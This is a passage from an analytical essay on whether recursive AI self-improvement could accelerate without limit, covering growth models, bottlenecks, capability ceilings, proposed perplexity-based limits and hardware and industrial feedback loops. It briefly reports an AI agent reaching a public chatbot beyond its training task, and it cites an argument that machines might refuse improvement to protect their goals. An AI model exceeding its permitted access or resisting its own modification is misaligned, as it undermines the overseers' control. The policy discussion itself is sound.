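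All of these calculations also assume that the equation has the right form. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that designing machines may be more like chess, with much steeper diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, as in the post's example, a machine that went from 100 points to 10,000 would gain only twice as many points a month as before, and its intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line. The author, who has studied how much computers gain from extra resources, finds this very plausible but accepts that nobody can know. AI progress so far looks nothing like a straight line, though companies have also been adding staff and chips very quickly.

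### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They follow the effect of an improvement around a loop:

1. Algorithmic efficiency doubles, which raises the score of new models by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. The better models make research more productive.
3. More productive research raises efficiency again, although the next improvement is harder to find.

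The third step uses rough historical figures. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and so have research staff and chips, which puts r at 1. Research effort therefore has to double with each doubling of efficiency just to keep growth steady. If staff and chips stay the same, the 4.5 extra points have to double research productivity, which works out at about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

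Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The observed gain seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only one input to research.

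To reach the threshold, the 16-point gain would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive. Anthropic's more recent Slack polls gave about that figure, but they are weak evidence. The internal model employees were using is also probably more than 16 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. If r were 1.4, close to the average from Ho and Whitfill, the threshold would fall to about 11% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training and other methods are included. If research effort has still only tripled, the threshold is about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. So plausible errors in these inputs could reverse their conclusion that the loop is too weak.

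Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from different views of how much AI helps. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop as weak as Naam's would mean that the 16 points had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is plausible, since technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

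Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

These results conflict less with the estimates of r than they appear to, because Chan and colleagues describe what might happen once AI does all of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues and Naam describe the present, when people still do much of it. If a new model does its part of the work twice as fast, a whole project becomes 1.1 times as fast when AI's part takes up 20% of the time, 1.7 times as fast at 80%, and twice as fast when AI does everything. The same improvement in AI therefore speeds up further research more when AI does a larger share of it.

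Cunningham and colleagues see signs that this is happening. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to divert scarce chips on that scale from experiments if the agents were of little use.

More recently, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the filing but also reports an objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' abilities. If the spending is responsible for the faster progress, the acceleration would end when the spending stopped growing.

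The loop could also strengthen suddenly. Smith's post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics at which AI systems went from hopeless to outstanding in about three years. He argues that both fields contain many fairly easy discoveries for anyone persistent enough to look for them. If he is right, AI systems doing this research could make a lot of progress before diminishing returns slowed them down.

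### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

The pace of progress alone cannot show whether the loop has crossed the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches this conclusion with a separate model, built around a number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

reproduction number = gain in later research productivity × share of the gain that survives ÷ added difficulty

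Suppose an advance could make later research 10% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because people cannot check all the agents' work and some ideas fail in the next training run. If the advance also makes further progress 4% harder, the reproduction number is 10% × 0.5 ÷ 4%, or 1.25, and the gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If it makes further progress 8% harder, the number is about 0.6 and the gains shrink toward zero.

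In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing this number. A rich company can therefore advance very fast with a loop too weak to sustain itself. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold, however, amplifies gains so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast amplification can happen. With a reproduction number of 1.25, the effect of an advance can grow by at most a quarter per cycle, however many chips the company has. If a cycle takes three months, the effect can grow by a factor of at most about 2.4 a year.

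Burtsev also shows why measuring one company at a time could be misleading. Suppose two companies learn from each other's papers, tools and former employees, so that each unit of progress at either one leads to 0.7 units in its own next cycle and 0.4 units at the other. Alone, each company's gains would die away. Together, they produce 1.1 units for every unit in the previous cycle, so their combined progress sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison uses only Anthropic's figures, so it could miss this kind of feedback between companies.

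### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, an improvement helps with further research immediately. In practice, developers first have to test it, build it into a system and often train that system. Ord calls the time for one full round the *generation time* and proves that it largely determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

If every round takes at least three months, only a limited number of rounds can fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability cannot reach infinity by any date, even if every gain is bigger than the last. But if the rounds get shorter quickly enough, ability can grow without limit in a finite time even when the gains are tiny. In Chalmers's example, the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before. On that schedule, a machine that added only one point per round would pass every finite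 score within four years.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had used the same timetable in a 1985 paper. He imagined that AI had taken over the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would make the artificial researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long.

In terms of the growth model, Solomonoff's example has a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Ord points out that real progress in chips has required ever more labour and money. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that the rounds could shrink more slowly than by halving each time and still produce a singularity. The total time is finite if the second round takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth and so on, but infinite if they take a half, a third, a quarter and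 so on.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today. The table shows how many times faster computers become.

| Time since the start | Solomonoff's example | With a floor of three months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
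| 5 years | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 8 |

The floor makes no difference for the first three and a half years. After that, the rounds stop getting shorter and growth becomes exponential, at a factor of 16 a year. This removes the singularity, but computers still improve more in one year than they would have in seven at the original pace.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades and improving pre-training takes months, while an agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if everything else stays the same. The experiments in which agents edited their own code but not their language models support this. Ord considers it plausible that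 progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a fast exponential rate once they reached their minimum length, and eventually level off near some limit.

Growth could still accelerate after the rounds stopped getting shorter, if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Suppose an AI system improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Ord shows that this is the normal result in models with a fixed generation time whenever the percentage gains keep rising. It cannot happen in the standard equation, where any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Forecasters who rely on that equation could therefore mistake a few months of rising growth rates for a sign of a coming singularity.

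Generation time also matters for finite speed-ups. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the last few doublings before the tenfold speed-up take only two or three weeks each, far less than a long training run. If the company could upgrade its artificial researchers only once every three months, the tenfold speed-up would take a little over three years instead of 17 months, with the same λ and β. Repeated post-training could bring some upgrades sooner, so the true delay would depend on how much of each improvement had to wait for a new base model.

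In the imagined war where the machines' designs improve every month, the time between revisions never gets shorter. Even so, if each revision made the machines 10% more capable, after 36 revisions they would be about 31 times as capable as the originals. If each revision added only 2%, they would be about twice as capable.

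## What could bring the improvement to a halt?

A shortage of chips or data, a physical limit, or a decision by whoever is in charge could interrupt the compounding of thirty-six monthly gains. But an obstacle that only slows progress gives little support to the assumption that machines would stop at human level. For them to stay there, something would have to halt their progress near that level and keep it from resuming.

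### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so an idea is of limited use without chips to try it on. Suppose again that artificial researchers give a company 400 times as much labour while its stock of chips stays the same. How much faster the research goes depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If labour and chips matter equally at the start, a standard equation is

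research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × chips^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Multiplying the labour by 400 produces about 110 times the research if the elasticity is 2, but slightly less than twice as much if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the output. Any elasticity below 1 imposes a ceiling of this kind.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute in two ways. When they measured compute as a company's unadjusted research compute, the estimate suggested that labour and compute were substitutes, which would allow an explosion through better software alone. But the two came out as complements, which would rule out such an explosion, when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model the company could run.

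The answers differ because the largest training runs grew along with the companies' supply of chips. A company with ten times as many chips has ten times as much compute for experiments, but if its leading model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more near-full-size experiments than before.

Nobody knows which count is right. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the scale of a leading model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and artificial researchers might find better ways to do it. The possible need for large experiments is probably the most serious near-term obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration. It is a much weaker reason to expect a halt, because even under the pessimistic specification, progress continues as long as companies keep buying chips.

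### Training data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are.

The main way around this is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It suits AI research fairly well, but in biology, feedback from the real world is often slower, noisier and more expensive.

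A data shortage could cause a long plateau in some fields without stopping self-improvement in AI research, where it matters most.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do every research task except a few, such as deciding which result to trust, those few limit how fast research advances. Chan and colleagues report that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress.

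Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, built a model of this problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant one, and therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

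A company needs AI to become more efficient as well as able to do more tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 3,000 more. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover a wider range of work, and total research capacity never exceeds that of 4,000 researchers.

If AI gets more efficient but learns no new tasks, the human tasks become the bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, the most research a company can do with unlimited efficiency is

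human research capacity × (share of tasks that only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 90% | About 370 times |
| 99% | About 134,000 times |

These maximums are higher than the limit given by the simple rule, which is that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster. The rule assumes that extra output on one task can never make up for a shortage on another, but at 0.61 it partly can. For example, a great many automated experiments might compensate for a mediocre choice of what to test.

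The maximum set by human tasks keeps rising as AI takes over more of them, so progress can accelerate without full automation. For the acceleration to continue, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the amount of automated labour and this maximum. Tadepalli measures how many times each one doubles per doubling of research effort, and calls the two figures the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Both must be above 1, so a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other.

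Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months. He assumes each doubling removes the same fraction of the tasks still left to people. His central estimate of these returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency returns, he gets 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also drew random values from each input's range of uncertainty, and 49% of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration.

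That is close to even odds, and most of the uncertainty is about efficiency. If the central estimate of efficiency returns is 7% too high, the true value is below 1. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's draws, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate looks safer but depends on a benchmark. Naam's criticism applies here, because agents' time horizons on OpenAI's own work grew more slowly than METR's chart predicted. Still, capability progress would be too slow only if it were less than about 30% as fast as Tadepalli's central estimate.

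Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for training and experiments, covering only the compute that runs artificial researchers. The 49% would fall if a shortage of chips for experiments tightly constrained progress. In the draws without an explosion, AI keeps improving, but its growth rate gradually falls, with people and chips held fixed.

### Long training runs

Long training runs limit how often a company can produce a new base model. Developers could get around this by repeating post-training or by using methods that reach a given level of ability with less training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far training can be reduced.

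This obstacle limits speed rather than ability, like the three-month floor in Solomonoff's example. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade, bringing many of the dangers of an explosion without changing the shape of the curve.

### Ceilings

A bottleneck limits the pace, but a ceiling limits how capable a system can become. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off:

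growth rate = *k* × (1 − *A* ÷ *K*)

*A* is the system's ability, *K* is the ceiling, and *k* is the growth rate when ability is far below the ceiling. The growth rate is 90% of *k* when ability is at a tenth of the ceiling, 50% at half the ceiling, and 10% at nine-tenths.

If this equation were right and the ceiling were at twice human ability, progress would have slowed by half by the time machines reached human level. The leading models show no such slowdown on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is only weak evidence against a low ceiling, because companies have been adding staff and chips, and a steady rise on the index need not mean a steady rise in underlying ability.

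Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that an intelligence explosion might reach. From the one that might come first to the most distant, they are:

1. **The starting system.** Some weakness in the first self-improving AI could make it stall. The coding agents that could rewrite their own tools but not their language model had this problem. People could get around it by starting again with a different system.
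2. **Training data.** Much of what people know never gets written down, including physical skills and facts about particular workplaces. A very intelligent system might be unable to learn some skills without that information, and would have to collect it by acting in the world.
3. **The kind of algorithm.** Even the best possible neural network might make far worse use of its compute than some other design. Only a new kind of algorithm would then help.
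4. **The kind of hardware.** Even the best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits set by physics.
5. **Resources.** The solar system has one star, while the galaxy has about 200 billion. A civilisation spreading at a steady speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time, which means eight times as much space when the time doubles. Exponential growth eventually outruns this.
6. **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts about the world. It could not reliably forecast a chaotic system such as the weather months ahead, and it would lose a chess game if it started with only a king against a competent opponent with a full set of pieces.

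Ord thinks self-improvement could level off long before the last of these ceilings, though discussions sometimes assume it would continue that far. He also thinks different intelligence explosions could end at different levels. This is a good reason not to picture the result as an all-knowing machine. But only the first three ceilings could plausibly be near human level, and each of those three depends on today's systems or methods, which people can change.

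### A physical limit in numbers

The physics of computing gives some idea of how far away the distant ceilings are. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 joules a second, so the same power could pay for at most

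20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary widely. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and if each carries about one signal a second, the total is 10¹⁴ signals a second. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance at its tasks. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the computer would erase 10¹⁸ bits a second, about 7,000 times fewer than Landauer's limit allows.

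The gap suggests that brains are not at the limit of what physics allows. A machine also doesn't have to run on 20 watts, as a brain does. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses five million times as much power.

But the comparison doesn't mean that a machine could be 7,000 times as intelligent as a person, because more operations don't bring a proportionate gain in intelligence. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that works near the limit, either. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an operation in the brain. If the chemistry inside each neuron matters in detail, the brain may be doing far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information rather than to computing in general, and a computer could in principle perform many steps without erasing anything.

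### Stopping on purpose

People could also halt AI progress while further improvement is still possible. In September 2026 OpenAI briefly paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and later cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said it made that decision independently of any security incidents.

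These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while, even when stopping is expensive, but they are poor evidence that anyone could keep AI at a fixed level. OpenAI published the safety report for two new models in mid-November. A six-week delay also moves later advances back by about six weeks without lowering the level AI eventually reaches.

Longer-lasting limits would need agreement on what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability it gave to the token that actually came next), so a lower score means better prediction. With the usual natural logarithm, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model is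 about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, Pachocki thinks that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress might then outpace safety work. He didn't propose a number or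 a date for the first limit.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further by arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to InfoCom, they want limits even on well-behaved systems because they believe a fully aligned AI could still escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand.

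Even if every company accepted this proposal, machines would not stop at human level, because the limit only concerns how far past that level they may go. The limit would also rise as people became more capable and as developers gained confidence in their safeguards. Downes (2026) calls the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post. That seems too harsh, since a limit of the kind Pachocki describes could hold for years if nobody found a better way to monitor advanced models. But the criticism is fair as long as no one has chosen a first limit.

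### Can one number define the limit?

Perplexity tracks a model's general ability before anyone knows what the model can do, whether people or machines found the improvement. But it is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's score per token.

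Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 91. If one system splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.60 would stop only one of the companies, although neither model is better. Scoring both models on the same passage and dividing by the number of characters would remove this problem, but not differences in the models' training data. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

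Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mint's *Explained* lists this as one of the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the progress between them. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, so this is an objection to relying on one score rather than to having limits.

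Later limits are also hard to set. Text is never fully predictable, so perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows what its minimum is. Pachocki expects small reductions in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence near that minimum. If he is right, evenly spaced perplexity limits would allow larger and larger gains in intelligence between safety checks.

### Holding competitors to it

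A company that wants to stay ahead can't pause alone for longer than its lead. OpenAI argues that common standards would solve this, because a cautious company would no longer fall behind a careless one. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards and what role governments would play.

The existing agreement is weak. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord relies mainly on the companies regulating themselves, and Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

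Ord mentions that governments could legally limit how much AI may improve each month, enforce pauses at certain levels of ability, or ban particular kinds of self-improvement. A speed limit would give people more time to adapt but would not stop progress. At 5% a month, ability would still rise by about 80% a year and almost 350-fold in ten years.

Enforcement would be easiest at first, because few organisations can afford to train a leading system and large data centres are hard to hide. It would gradually become harder as better methods made training cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a system that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $2 million in five years. A government would then have to watch far more organisations or also restrict research into better methods. Restricting research would be harder, because companies use their newest systems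 internally first and, as Chan and colleagues warn, could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. They recommend standard reports to governments and independent auditors.

A long halt is still possible. If governments saw further progress as a threat to their own survival, they might agree to inspections that seem unthinkable now. But a single large developer outside the agreement could end the halt.

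### One power that freezes development

A single dominant power could ban better AI without having to worry about rivals breaking an agreement. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution keep the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. A dominant state could use such an institution to enforce the ban.

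Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, officials lost faith and later generations wanted something else. AI systems would not grow old, and an institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and the institution resets every copy each year to match the majority. The chance that most copies are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. AI systems could then check officials, including other AI systems, against the stored description and replace any that had drifted from it.

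Besides preserving a description, which is easier, the institution needs AI systems that reliably follow it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues assume that people could solve this problem with enough effort. The institution would also have to be strong enough to put down any rebellion or attack, so their longest forecasts assume that it has most of the world's economic and military power behind it.

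A ruler who wanted security, wealth or scientific knowledge might lock in that goal and still keep improving the machines that served it. A freeze on AI progress is more likely if the dominant power sees better AI as the main threat to its position. If that power is itself an AI, it might fear that a successor would have different goals, the same worry that leads machines to refuse improvement in Salib's argument.

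A freeze imposed by a dominant power is the most plausible way for AI to stay at one level for a very long time, but that level would probably be well above human. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a state that won power this way would already have superhuman systems. A power that became dominant by other means could impose a freeze earlier. Both cases require one side to be dominant, so neither can explain two evenly matched sides fighting for thirty years with the same machines.

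## Would better AI also keep the rest of technology advancing?

The stopping assumption covers other technology as well as intelligent machines. Even if AI kept improving, weapons, power stations and medicines might not, because much of the work of improving them happens outside a computer.

Suppose it takes two years to find a promising molecule for a new cancer drug and ten more to test it and get it approved. If AI finds the molecule in an afternoon, the drug still takes ten years. AI might shorten the testing too, by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail, but it can't find out in a week how many patients will be alive in five years. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI well ahead of people in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

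By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A century in five years is a twentyfold speed-up, so the drug that takes twelve years would have to be ready in about seven months. That seems unachievable for medicines whose effects take years to appear, unless simulations could replace most trials. Fields with quick experiments, such as battery chemistry, have a better chance of speeding up that much.

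### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI system could therefore keep getting better at finding new training methods while remaining mediocre at running a steelworks.

The link between the two can be written as

growth in broad capabilities = growth in algorithmic efficiency × passthrough

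where passthrough is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 7% faster but also cuts the passthrough by 13%. AI software then improves at an accelerating rate, while the growth of broad capabilities slows by about 7% with each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues think the passthrough could shrink in this way if practical fields ran short of data.

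They expect a narrow acceleration to reach well beyond AI research, into mathematics and most programming, because a computer can check the answers there. Progress in those fields might eventually spill over into others.

Recent results in mathematics fit this description. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can repeat those checks, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the paper. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

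A case from biology is more disputed. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a research group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If the group is right, the case is good evidence that AI can help specialists who have already done years of work, but weak evidence that it can make such discoveries without them.

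### Better chips from better AI

AI can also speed up its own progress by designing better chips to train and run its successors. This hardware loop is much slower than the software loop, in which each round takes from seconds to several months.

OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of how long a round takes. OpenAI's engineers began using the AI model o3-mini to help with the design in early 2025. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom took nine months to get from an initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems* that OpenAI planned to start installing the chip by the end of 2026, with a wider rollout in 2027. A round therefore took about two years, even with what OpenAI believes was the fastest development of any comparable chip. By then, OpenAI had replaced o3-mini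 several times over.

The loop is also incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño to train new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia. The chip can help indirectly by running the agents that do research.

OpenAI later reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models' changes cut the circuit area by an estimated 13% in one main part of Jalapeño and 10% in another, and that the changes worked in the manufactured chip. The company also claimed gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area on circuits for chip maker AMD's next flagship graphics processor. It described this as about a year of progress in less than five months. The model rewrote the code that describes the circuits and used standard industry software to verify that each new version still behaved correctly.

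The evidence for these gains comes mostly from OpenAI. It says that AMD verified smaller, single-digit gains on a different chip, and that AMD has put some of the graphics changes into a design it sent for manufacturing. AMD would have little reason to manufacture changes that did nothing. However, both companies benefit if the gains look large. OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement that lets it acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, partly depending on AMD's share price. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* repeats the time saving only as an allegation. "Up to 14%" describes the best result, so the typical gain was presumably smaller.

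Even taken at face value, the 14% gain is modest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware increases the compute available for AI by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a 14% gain equals about four months of ordinary progress. Tuning an existing design may also reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that software already using half of a chip's power can at most become twice as fast.

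New designs may offer larger gains than changes to existing ones. OpenAI tested its models on two small, publicly available processors, and every model scored higher when it designed a processor from written requirements than when it tried to improve the existing one. The models may have gained part of this advantage by leaving out features that didn't count in the speed test.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field helps research in others. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The 5% is enough because two loops reinforce each other. Better software and better hardware each make research on the other more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research of every kind. Cunningham and colleagues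 think the money loop already operates in AI companies, which spend their growing revenue on chips, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

The date can't be taken literally if each round has a minimum length. If a round of chip design takes at least two years, at most three rounds fit into six years. The simulation is more convincing as a reason to expect hardware and software to accelerate together than as a forecast of when they will.

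### Factories that build factories

The longest feedback loop involves factories. Today, a company that doubles its machinery also needs more workers, and new workers take about twenty years to grow up. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and output would grow exponentially even if nobody invented anything. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would therefore raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

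The speed depends on how long machines take to build a complete copy of themselves, including their mines and power supply. If each copy took two years, there would be 32 times as many machines after ten years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson, who also worked on the six-year simulation, and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three stages of such an "industrial explosion". AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots without people, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, and discuss the possibility of industry doubling every week.

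Weekly doubling could not last long. If a one-tonne machine and all its copies copied themselves every week, there would be more than two billion tonnes of machinery after 31 weeks, more than the world's annual steel production. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss limits from natural resources.

Living things show that physics allows fast self-copying, but it is unclear how close machines could get to their speed. One reader of Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *The industrial explosion* objected to treating biological reproduction as an upper limit, because evolution may not have found the fastest design. This is fair in principle, but bacteria build themselves from common chemicals at ordinary temperatures, while today's robots need motors, magnets and chips from factories on several continents.

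80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the feedback loops outside software might take five to 20 years to transform the world, compared with a few months for better algorithms. It also describes the broader case for acceleration as more robust than most people realise. That seems right in one respect, because copying a working factory requires no new ideas and so can continue even if research gets much harder.

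### If the machines had to make their own chips

In stories of rebellion, the machines usually break with the society that built them. They would then have to run an industry that currently depends on millions of people. To keep making advanced chips, they would need:

- **Designs and design software**, which they could store and improve themselves.
- **Raw materials**, including extremely pure silicon and light-sensitive chemicals that only a few companies make well.
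- **Lithography machines**, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the type that prints the finest patterns, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts.
- **Chip factories** with almost no dust, a steady supply of electricity and very clean water.
- **Mines, refineries and transport** to supply everything else.
- **Robots** that can repair all of this, and factories that make spare parts for the robots.

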